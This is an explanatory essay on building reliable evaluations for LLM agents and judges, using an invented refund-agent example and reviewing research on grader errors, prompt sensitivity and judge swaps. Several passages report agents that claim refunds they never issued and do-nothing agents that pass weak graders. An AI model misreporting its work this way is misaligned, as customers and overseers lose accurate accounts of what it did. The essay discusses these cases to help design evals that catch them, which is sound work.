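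With both grades, a developer can locate a fault much faster than with only a wrong final answer. If the search returned the right document and the answer is still wrong, the fault is probably in the prompt or the model. But deeptanshu goes too far in saying that the answer can't be right without the right documents. IMDA gives a counterexample in which the answer is right even though the documents are irrelevant. A component eval would report a failure there that the user never experienced. An eval of the writing step that supplies hand-picked documents is like a unit test with a mock. A good score on it is little evidence of how the model handles the muddled set of documents that the real search returns.

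Component evals can also be brittle. Suppose a team records the number of the passage that retrieval should find for each question, and later splits its documents into shorter passages. The recorded numbers are now wrong, so the eval fails even though retrieval works as well as before. The team could avoid this by checking whether the retrieved text contains the needed fact. But if the team drops retrieval and gives the model all the documents at once, there is no retrieved text to check, while an end-to-end eval of the same questions still works.

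Google's rules of thumb about public interfaces suggest which component evals are worth maintaining. A search service shared by several products has its own users, who will notice if it gets worse, so it merits evals at its own interface. A step that rewrites the question before the search, and exists only to feed one prompt, is like the helper code that Google would test through its callers. A developer may well want a quick eval of that step while working on it, to see whether a change helped. But that eval should be the first thing to delete when the pipeline changes, and a drop in its score is no reason to hold back a release if users still get the right answers.

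## A worked example: two evals of one support agent under six changes

The shop, the customer and both evals in this example are invented. Rosa bought a desk lamp for $40 from an online shop. It arrived ten days ago, she hasn't used it, and she writes to the shop's support agent to ask for a refund. The shop refunds unused goods within 30 days of delivery, so she qualifies.

The agent is a language model with four tools, which verify a customer's identity, look up an order, search the shop's policy documents and issue a refund. It has to ask Rosa who she is, so during the eval a second model plays her and answers from a short list of facts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of support agents for a fictional shop and a fictional airline, works in much the same way.

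The developer of Eval A watched one successful run and wrote down what happened. Eval A passes if:

- the reply is exactly "Your refund of $40.00 has been processed.";
- the agent verified the identity, looked up the order, searched the policy and issued the refund, in that order;
- the system prompt contains the sentence "Always verify the customer before refunding."

The developer of Eval B started from what Rosa and the shop need. Eval B passes if:

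- the database holds exactly one refund for this order, for $40;
- no other business record has changed;
- the identity service recorded a successful check of Rosa before the refund;
- the agent told Rosa that she will get $40.

B's third check concerns a step rather than a result. It belongs in B because the shop requires every customer to prove who they are before getting a refund, so the step isn't just an implementation detail.

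Anthropic has published an illustrative refund eval that falls between A and B. It checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, but it also requires calls to tools with particular names, one of which must refund no more than $100. Anthropic presents it to show different grader types, not as a model to copy. If it were applied unchanged to Rosa's case, it could pass an agent that refunded $90 for a $40 lamp, and it would fail a good agent if somebody renamed a tool.

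### Six changes

Over the following year, the shop's developers make three changes that don't matter to Rosa. They reword the system prompt, so the sentence about verification becomes "Confirm who the customer is before any refund." They merge the identity check and the order lookup into one tool. They also move to a new model, which writes "Good news, Rosa! **$40** is on its way back to your card."

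Then a fault in retrieval makes the policy search return last year's policy, which allowed refunds for only 14 days. Later, a fault in the payment system makes the refund tool report success without writing a refund. Finally, the company decides that a supervisor must approve any refund above $25. The developers update the agent, which now correctly passes Rosa's request to a supervisor.

| Change | Effect on customers | Eval A | Eval B |
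|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reworded | None | Fails: false alarm | Passes |
| Two tools merged | None | Fails: false alarm | Passes |
| New model formats replies differently | None | Fails: false alarm | Passes |
| Retrieval serves an outdated policy | Some customers wrongly refused | Passes: miss | Passes: miss |
| Refund announced but never written | No money | Passes: miss | Fails, correctly |
| New refund limit | New requirement | Fails until edited | Fails until edited |

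Eval A gives a false alarm after each of the three harmless changes and misses both faults. Eval B gives no false alarms and misses one fault. The example favours B by design. Eval A would still catch some faults, such as an agent skipping the identity check, because the order of calls would change.

B still works after the tools are merged only because it checks the identity service's own records. If it had checked for a call to a tool named "verify_identity", it would have failed too, even though the shop still verified Rosa before paying her.

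Under the new limit, the agent is right and the success criteria are out of date, so the change belongs in neither column of errors and somebody has to edit both evals. B's expected result becomes no refund and one request to a supervisor, with a matching message to Rosa. A needs a new reply, a new sequence of calls and possibly another sentence from the prompt. If the company had set the limit without telling the developers, the old agent would have kept refunding $40 and both evals would have kept passing it, because nobody would have given the graders the new rule.

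Agents commonly fail by reporting a refund they didn't make. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a set of business tasks called Thinkingbox, measured how many failed trials would pass weaker checks. Of nearly 80,000 failures, 81% ended with a proper closing message and included at least one tool call meant to change the database. When the last tool response also had to show no error, 67% still passed. Almost all of these trials counted as failures because the final database didn't match the expected one, so the figures measure disagreement with that comparison, not with an independent judge. The results also support B's second check, since about 43% of the failures left an extra, unintended change, while 25% lacked an expected one.

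### Repairing Eval B

B misses the outdated policy because Rosa's lamp arrived ten days ago, so she qualifies for a refund under both policies. Grading her case more strictly wouldn't help. B needs a task in which the two policies lead to different results, such as a customer whose lamp arrived 20 days ago. The current policy gives him a refund and last year's doesn't, so the agent would fail this task when the search returns last year's policy.

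It should also have a task in which the outdated policy is too generous. For example, if the shop has stopped refunding gift cards and a customer asks for a refund on one, the correct result is no refund. Anthropic recommends this balance after building evals for web search, where testing only questions that need a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything. A refund agent tested only on valid claims could likewise get a perfect score by approving every request.

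When the correct result of a task is "no refund", checking the database can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that does nothing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found this fault in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. An agent that took no action received full marks on 23 of the 146 airline and banking tasks they examined. So the gift-card task must also check that the agent told the customer it was refusing and gave the right reason.

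The agent can't be relied on to notice the outdated policy by itself. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents' runs and replayed them with an altered tool response. For the weakest of their five agents, retrying raised success after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, that agent succeeded only 3 or 4 times in 10, whatever remedy they tried. An outdated policy is harder to detect because it looks like a current one and, unlike a timeout, produces no error message.

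B's other weakness is that a failure doesn't show which part of the system caused it. If the customer with the 20-day-old lamp gets no refund, the search may have returned the wrong policy, the model may have misread the right one, or the refund tool may be broken. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents who see an end-to-end score move by a few points and don't know why. It recommends adding small evals of single behaviours, such as whether an agent looks up today's weather or answers from memory, to complement end-to-end evals.

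Three component evals are enough for the shop:

- **Policy search.** Ask how long after delivery a customer may return a lamp, and check that the retrieved text gives the 30-day rule.
- **Refund decision.** Give the model the current policy and an order, and check whether it decides correctly.
- **Refund tool.** Issue a refund in the test database without any model and read it back. Then break the connection and check that the tool reports an error.

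If the 20-day task and the policy search fail while the other two pass, the developers should check the documents. If the end-to-end tasks fail and the only other failure is the refund tool, the model is probably fine.

Two of B's own checks can also go wrong. The result of "No other business record has changed" depends on what the team counts as a business record. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a banking extension of τ-bench that compared whole databases, including a log of tool calls. An agent that made one extra, valid lookup changed the log and failed. A later version fixed this but still failed an agent that opened an account nobody had asked for. B should compare refunds, orders and balances, and ignore logs.

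The check on what the agent told Rosa depends on somebody having worked out the right amount. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a τ²-bench task in which a customer asked for the total cost of her remaining flights. The two flights cost $402 and $306, or $708 in total, but the grader searched the reply for "1628", so the agent failed even though it had done everything correctly in the database. The banking extension had a similar error. Its reference solution gave a refund of $8 until the maintainers noticed a free cash-machine allowance and corrected the refund to $14.50. For Rosa, the eval can take the amount from her order instead of using a number somebody typed into the grader.

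### How to design an eval like B

The developer should write the objective before the grader. For the shop, it might be: "A customer whose order qualifies gets back what she paid, once, after proving who she is, and knows how much to expect." All four of B's checks follow from that sentence, but none of A's do. Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. If two members of the shop's staff disagree about whether Rosa should also get her postage back, they have found a gap in the policy, and it's better to find it before anyone writes code.

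Rosa's message, the facts she knows, the starting database and the expected result all go in the data. The prompt, model, tools and retrieval go in the system under test, because the developers may replace any of them. This split follows Pesok's rule about constants and variables, and it is why nobody had to edit B for the first three changes. The customers' messages should be real where the shop has them. tidyverse advises using actual support tickets without correcting the spelling or removing irrelevant details, since the product will receive messages in that state.

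The eval should also share its code with the live product, so the shop's eval should send Rosa's message to the same function that the website calls, connected to a test database. Pesok allows one exception, an added instruction telling the model to put its final answer between tags so that simple code can find it. That suits a letter-counting app but suits Rosa's case less well, because the wording of the reply is part of what she receives and an extra instruction might change it.

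The grader should check only what the task states, either in the customer's message or in the company policy available to the agent. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so an agent could do the work and fail. Rosa never asks the shop to verify her identity, but Zhang and colleagues point out that many refund duties are in company policy, not in the request. B may check for verification as long as the agent has access to the policy that requires it.

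Finally, the grader should accept every form of a correct answer. "$40", "40 dollars" and "forty dollars" all mean the same thing to Rosa. Anthropic found that a grader on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". A guide to *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, includes an example grader that asks a model whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, so that 3+2x is accepted where the reference answer is 2x+3. How much variation to accept depends on the task. Rounding is harmless in many scientific results, but $39 is the wrong refund for a $40 lamp. Zhang and colleagues tell the models that write their graders to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right answers from wrong ones.

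Accepting any reply similar to Eval A's reference reply is only a partial fix. The usual method turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are. Pike, who interviewed more than a hundred engineers building on language models, found that most teams use some check like this. He calls such checks "fundamentally change-detectors", because a new model that gives much better answers would fail them all. They can also miss serious errors. "Your refund of $400.00 has been processed" is very similar to the reference reply, and a reply that falsely announces a refund can match it exactly. Similarity checks are still useful for quickly finding the 3% of replies that changed after an edit, provided a person then reads those replies and decides whether the change matters.

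### Keeping the data apart from the system

Some evaluation frameworks, such as Inspect and vitals, build in this separation. Their evals have a dataset, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. For the shop, each row of the dataset holds a customer's request, the starting records and the expected result. The solver is the whole support agent, and the scorer is the code for B's checks.

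*Tasks*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, explains how to write evals that work with any solver. A developer can substitute another agent with one command-line option and keep the same dataset and scorer. Preparation that every agent needs, such as loading Rosa's order into the test database, can go in a setup step that always runs. Inspect can also apply a new scorer to old logs. If the shop's developers loosen the check on the amount, they can see how the new check would have graded last month's runs without paying for new ones.

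This structure makes a good design easier but doesn't enforce it. A scorer in Inspect can still look for particular tool names in the transcript, and merging two tools will then break it. By default, Inspect's ready-made grader for factual answers uses the model under evaluation as the judge, according to the institute's guide. Unless a team names a fixed judge, changing the agent's model would also change the judge, and the team couldn't tell which change had moved the score.

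### Making harmless changes on purpose

The table of six changes was a test of the two evals, done on paper. A team can run the same kind of test on a real eval before relying on it. An eval takes a version of the agent as input and returns a verdict, so methods for testing other programs also apply to it.

One of these methods tests programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred decimal places, but sin(π − x) always equals sin x, so a program that gives different results for the two has a fault. Chen, Cheung and Yiu called this metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), and proposed deriving further tests from a test that had apparently succeeded. In an example from the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a program that labels a sentence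 as positive should still do so after a word is replaced with its synonym.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) states the general rule that whenever a certain relation holds between two inputs, a corresponding relation should hold between their outputs. In that work the model is under test, so the text varies and the prompt has to stay the same. Here the eval is under test, so Rosa's request stays the same and the agent varies. The relation is that if two versions of the agent serve customers equally well, the eval should give both the same verdict, apart from chance.

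The shop's developers could rename a tool, reorder the paragraphs of the system prompt, or tell the model to write in shorter sentences, and run B after each change. But it is hard to know that a change is harmless. Pike has heard of teams whose product got worse after they corrected a typo in a prompt. If B's score falls after a rewording, the rewording may have hurt customers, so someone must read the transcripts before blaming the eval.

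Testing the grader without running the agent takes less compute and keeps the agent's randomness out of the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues take a reference solution, add something harmless such as an extra lookup, and check that the grader still passes the result, which they call an equivalent. For Rosa, equivalents would include a run that reads her order twice and one that says "forty dollars". No model has to run unless one of the graders is a model.

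### Planting faults

Harmless changes can only reveal false alarms. An eval that passes everything would raise none, so the team also has to make the agent worse on purpose and check that the score falls.

Programmers have planted faults for this purpose since at least 1970, when Gerald Weinberg described adding known bugs to a program and seeing how many its testers found. The idea came from a US air-defence system that used a similar trick to keep radar operators alert. Richard Lipton proposed a more systematic version, now called mutation testing, as a student in 1971 and published it with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program with one small fault in each, and the tests' score is the percentage of faulty copies they reject.

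Zhang and colleagues use the reference solution again to test graders. The grader must reject an agent that does nothing and also reject near-misses, which are made by removing one step or moving one value to its neighbour. Near-misses for Rosa would be a refund of $41, two refunds of $40, a refund before the identity check, and a correct refund with a message promising $400. They then delete one check from the grader at a time. If the developers delete B's check on the message and every verdict stays the same, none of their examples was testing that check.

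On 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks, the official grader passed the reference and the equivalents and rejected every wrong run. On another 33, it rejected a do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near-misses. It never rejected an equivalent, so its only errors on these tasks were accepting wrong runs, and a test made only of harmless changes would have missed them.

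A team can also plant faults in the agent. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) took ten multi-agent systems, including an airline customer service desk. They made 1,084 faulty versions by cutting handoffs between agents, redirecting tools and changing permissions, and ran them 29,601 times. A set of tests modelled on ordinary task-success evals caught 56% of the detectable faults and 50% of the faults that could lead an agent to make a forbidden tool call.

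The second figure deserves more weight, because a forbidden call that succeeds is a real failure however the system works internally. For the first, a fault counted as caught if the record of tools and handoffs differed from the original, and one of the planted "faults" only renamed a tool to a near-synonym. Eval A would score very well by that standard. The paper also stresses that its baseline tests caught only 19% to 28% of cases where a restriction was removed. But the tool still couldn't be called in those versions, so it isn't clear that a customer would have lost anything.

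That result exposes a gap in B. Suppose somebody deletes the code that blocks refunds to unverified customers. The agent will probably still ask Rosa to prove who she is, and she always does, so B passes. To catch this fault, B needs a task in which a caller demands Rosa's refund but can't prove he is Rosa. Adding it gives B four end-to-end tasks: Rosa's lamp, the 20-day-old lamp, the gift card and the impostor.

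A planted fault also has to be a real fault. *SSCBench* (2026) plants faults, such as a wrong return date, in τ-bench's shop and airline. It keeps a case only if the fault is valid and the agent could have found evidence against it before relying on it.

Teams that use an LLM judge should test it in both directions too. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested judges with edits that should change the verdict and with edits to layout, wording or length alone that should not. On two of the three benchmarks where they tried both, layout changes disrupted the judges' verdicts more than paraphrasing did. They also gave four judges 16 agent transcripts edited to break the marking scheme and 16 edited to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the violations but wrongly failed only 1 of the good transcripts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly failed 4. Newer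 models have replaced these judges, and 16 transcripts is a small sample, but teams should count the two kinds of error separately.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the shop's developers make ten harmless changes and plant ten faults (all numbers here are invented). Eval A fails after six of the harmless changes and six of the faults. Eval B fails after one harmless change and eight faults.

| | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
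|---|---|---|
| Eval A | 6/10 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Eval B | 1/10 = 10% | 8/10 = 80% |

Eval A detects 60% of harmful changes, but it is useless here because it also fails after 60% of harmless ones. If 20 of the next 100 changes to the agent are harmful, A will fail after 12 of those and after 48 of the 80 harmless ones. Only 12 of its 60 failures, or 20%, will indicate a real fault, which is the same as the chance of a fault before anyone ran the eval. B will fail after 16 harmful changes and 8 harmless ones, so 67% of its failures will indicate a real fault, and only 4 of the 76 changes it passes will be harmful.

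Ten changes of each kind give only rough estimates. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the developers should keep adding to both lists as they encounter real changes and faults.

Chance variation in the agent adds false alarms whichever checks the developers choose. If a healthy agent succeeds in 95% of trials on each of B's four tasks, and the developers run each task once, at least one task will fail about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Running each task ten times, and raising an alarm if fewer than eight trials succeed, would cut the false alarm rate to about 1% per task, or 4.5% across all four. A fault that makes the agent fail half the time on one task would still set off the alarm about 95% of the time.

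Retrying failures takes less compute but works much worse. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of evals at the finance company Imprint, reports that the results are clear when all the evals pass or all fail, but that most runs fall somewhere in between. The engineer admits, with some embarrassment, to considering passing any eval that succeeds at least once in three tries. This rule would nearly eliminate false alarms, but an agent that failed to pay half of its refunds would still pass Rosa's task 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

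## Experiments that reword the prompt or change the grading

The six changes to Rosa's support agent were fictional, but researchers have tested the first one, rewording the prompt, on dozens of real models. They usually keep the model and the questions fixed, change the prompt's wording or layout in a way that should preserve its meaning, and compare the scores. If replacing a colon with a dash lowers a model's score by ten points, the original score depended partly on the prompt's punctuation.

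Researchers mostly report two numbers. The spread is the gap between a model's best and worst scores across all the wordings. The rank correlation compares how several models rank under two wordings. It is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If a new wording lowers every model's score by eight points, each model's spread is at least eight, but the rank correlation between the old and new wordings is 1, so anyone choosing a model would still choose the same one.

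Nearly all of these experiments use public exams rather than products. The most common are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; ARC, which has school science questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only formatting details such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and in the worst case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format about one time in seven.

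A year later, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, compared two common ways of asking the ARC science questions. One lists lettered options and takes the letter the model rates most likely, while the other leaves out the options and takes the most likely answer text. Mixtral-8x7B scored 81% with letters and 57% without. Falcon-7B scored 26% with letters, about what guessing gives with four options, and 40% without. Falcon-7B could presumably identify some correct answers but not match them to letters, so the two formats did not really test the same ability. Biderman and colleagues also describe a comparison of three independent implementations of MMLU, which gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently.

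### Which changes move the score

Evaluation prompts often begin with a few solved examples, and the evaluator chooses the character that separates them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as separators. MMLU scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B, enough to put any of these models in the lead. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

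That last figure is an extreme case. GPT-4o averaged 69% over all 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and few people would separate examples with a question mark. But more natural choices, such as "&" and "#", also lowered some models' scores. Naming the separator in the prompt is an easy remedy, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested a much wider range of changes on eight benchmarks. The changes fall into four groups: typos, extra spaces or missing small words in the question; padding such as quotation marks or blank lines; added context such as a persona; and paraphrases of the question by GPT-4o. The table gives the average drop in score, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice exams for four of the eight models tested.

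| | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaging words in the prompt lowers every model's performance by a similar amount, regardless of size. Padding the prompt badly hurts the small Llama model but barely affects the two commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced. Paraphrasing has almost no effect, except on GPT-5. These losses are somewhat inflated because each comes from the worst change in its group. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so a drop that happened by chance would be counted as an effect of the wording.

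The best-known result from *Brittlebench* is that a single change altered the relative ranking of the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63% of cases. This figure makes the rankings sound less stable than they are, because even one swap between neighbours counts as a new ranking, and neighbours may be a fraction of a point apart. With six models, one such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94, and two separate swaps give 0.89. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no solved examples, which is about two swaps. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines reordered the models much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

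Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording. For example, a hypothetical model answers 100 questions in ten wordings each. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance of its right-or-wrong results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 changeable questions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so wording accounts for 0.05/0.21, or 24%, of the variance. The share was somewhat above 25% for the commercial models tested and about half for most of the open-weight models. Because these were single runs, the researchers treat the shares as upper bounds.

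The hypothetical model could score exactly 70% under every wording if as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. An average score can therefore stay the same while many individual answers change. This matters little to someone reading a leaderboard, but it matters to a team whose regression suite has one task for each behavior that must not break.

### Did the meaning stay the same?

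Replacing words with synonyms is more likely to change a question's meaning than misplacing a space. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite exam questions in two ways. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the grammar, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

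Their own example suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the rewriting model changed the names of theories, although it had been told to keep technical terms. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The model changed this answer to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong one, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student who knew Maslow well might hesitate over the new version too.

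If many of the rewrites lost technical terms, the synonym version of MMLU was a harder test, and the other results fit that reading. Scores fell more for bigger models, as one would expect if they were the ones that had learned the terms, though the smallest models also had little to lose because they scored close to chance. A harder test lowers scores without changing the ranking much, and the ranking of the 23 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 with the original ranking on a stricter measure than the one in *Brittlebench*.

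Other evidence suggests that ordinary synonyms are fairly harmless. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) replaced only selected words, and models from four families kept giving their usual answer about 94% of the time. Romanou and colleagues checked their changes with an LLM judge, and had three human annotators also check the riskiest kinds. Of the checked cases, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. The losses they found from typos are therefore better evidence that models are brittle than the 7.7-point loss from synonyms.

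### Is the model brittle, or the grader?

Rewording a prompt can change a model's reply from "B" to "I have chosen option B". A grader that expects a bare letter will then mark the reply wrong even if B is correct, so scores vary across wordings because of the grader rather than the model.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models six exams, each with 12 prompt templates, and graded the results both with rigid methods and with an LLM judge. The rigid methods included text matching and, for multiple choice, comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

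On ARC, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four models graded both ways, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 with the rigid method and rose to 0.92 with the judge. The effect also appeared in an older model, Llama-2-7B, from the same family that had produced the 76-point spread. Its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2.

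Crude answer matching caused the unstable rankings, and fixing it does not require a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rigid method used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both).

There are three reasons not to dismiss all prompt sensitivity on this evidence. First, the two methods used on the multiple-choice exams differ in more than grading. The rigid method uses only the model's probabilities, whereas the judge reads the model's written reply. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own words.

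The rankings on GPQA remained unstable, with the correlation for the same four models rising only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues give 0.90 as their main figure for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models, which probably rank above the others however the prompt is worded.

The third reason comes from their human check. For each exam, students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, and 52% of those on GPQA, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template. On the rest, at least one template changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Hua and colleagues present the 73% figure as a sign of stability, which it is for an average score. The models always chose their most likely next word, so random sampling didn't cause the changes. The changes may be concentrated in questions where the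 model was close to guessing, which would make them rarer in a regression suite of easy tasks.

In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) asked 20 models to fill in missing sentences in stories and varied how detailed the instructions were. Moving from minimal to moderate detail raised automatic scores for similarity to the original sentences by 17%, but raised an LLM judge's ratings by only 3%. A team that looked only at similarity would think the new prompt had greatly improved the stories. The study doesn't test wording alone, because the longer instructions also gave the models more information about the task.

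*Brittlebench* fits the argument less well. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around the question and changed the layout of the options, but left the questions intact. When Romanou and colleagues paraphrased questions, most models' scores hardly changed, as Hua and colleagues would predict. But when they added typos to the questions, even the best models lost several points, and it's hard to see why a typo in a chemistry question would make a model write its answer in a form the grader can't read. Padding is more ambiguous, because an odd layout could plausibly change the form of the answer, and these exams asked for a bare letter.

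Using an LLM judge does not guarantee a stable ranking either. An LLM judge grades one of the tests that Kostić and colleagues used, which measures how well models follow clinical guidelines. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores on this test by only 1.25 points out of 50, but the ranking was less stable than on MMLU (0.89 against 0.98). The test has only 135 questions, so chance may explain some of the difference.

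### Swapping the judge

Replacing rigid matching with a judge adds another model to the eval, and that model will eventually need replacing too. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC, and every model's accuracy stayed within one point. This result is reassuring for the specific task of checking a reply against an answer key.

When there is no answer key, the result can depend on the choice of judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous replies to their own request. They had five LLM judges compare the same replies, showing each pair in both orders, and used each judge's verdicts to rank the nine systems that wrote the replies. Of the 36 pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 2 in the opposite order from the human voters.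 Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reversed 6, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, close to the 18 expected from a random order.

The votes record what users liked, so this doesn't prove that Haiku was more correct than Opus. But a team could change its conclusion about which system is better by changing the judge. A common precaution is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the humans on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so comparing their verdicts didn't reveal it. Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and agreed with the humans on 7 of them. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of the errors but left only 8 pairs with a conclusion. Without human votes, a team would see two judges agreeing in both cases and couldn't tell whether the check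 had removed any errors.

A judge that is given an answer key may not stick to it. *Judging Against the Reference (2026)* tested 13 LLM judges by replacing the correct answer in the key with a conflicting one, which the judges should then have marked replies against. On one set of science questions, the share of replies that Llama-3.3-70B marked correctly fell from 96% to 36% in the worst case. It seems to have relied on its training instead of the key. Judges of a company's support agent could make the same mistake with an unusual policy. If most shops refund gift cards and Rosa's shop does not, a judge may pass an agent that promises the refund, even if the judge was given the shop's policy.

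Upgrading to a larger or newer judge from the same model family is also risky. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's judges. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest gave a reliable improvement.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a constructed set of proposals, but the difference on the wider pool was too small to be sure of. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading a few of its reviews would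 not have revealed the problem.

The remedy depends on how the new judge differs from the old one. If it is uniformly more lenient, the team can adjust the scores. If it ranks the work differently, adjusting the old scores cannot reproduce the new order, so the team has to score everything again. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for that job. To find out which of these has happened, Zhang and Yang propose having both versions score a small set of examples of known quality, which takes about 200 model calls. They chose the thresholds for this check after seeing much of their data, though the check then gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

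When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the judge's own prompt, the new Mistral's scores spread out somewhat, while the old version's did not change. *The Coin Flip Judge? (2026)* reports a smaller test with two equivalent prompts for a judge that compares replies. Over 20 trials per question, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts.

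### The same weights at 0% and 73%

The most extreme recent case comes from *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026), a paper about a tool built at PayPal. The tool reads a description of a planned change to a product or policy and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. The paper compares these recommendations with what eventually happened to real changes.

On 11 of these cases, they asked a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B for its verdict with a generic prompt, and it scored 0%. The same model, with unchanged weights, scored 73% (8 out of 11) with the prompt that the live tool uses. Chance can't explain the gap, even with so few cases, because 0 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of at most about 28%, and 8 out of 11 with a true rate of at least about 39%.

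Under the generic prompt, the models gave answers such as "delay_release", "proceed_with_mitigations" and "rollback", which the scorer rejected because they were not among the five permitted labels. Whether these rejections are false alarms depends on who or what reads the answer. A manager would understand "delay_release", but a program that expects one of the five labels would fail, so in that case rejecting it is correct. "Rollback" is worse because it doesn't clearly match any of the five.

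In either case, the 0% is weak evidence about the tool's performance, because the tool never uses the generic prompt. Fine-tuning had made the model's output depend heavily on the live prompt, and of the three models in this test, the fine-tuned model did worst with the generic prompt and best with the live one. This strongly supports Pesok's advice that an eval should share its code with the product, since an eval with its own simplified prompt would have failed a working system.

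Khedar and colleagues then ran a larger test on 50 cases. With the live prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 62%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (46%), Claude Opus 4.8 (44%) and GPT-5.2 (38%). After they added a paragraph that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging, Sonnet 5 scored 80%, the fine-tuned model 78%, Opus 4.8 68% and GPT-5.2 66%. The differences between the fine-tuned model and the other three were no longer statistically significant.

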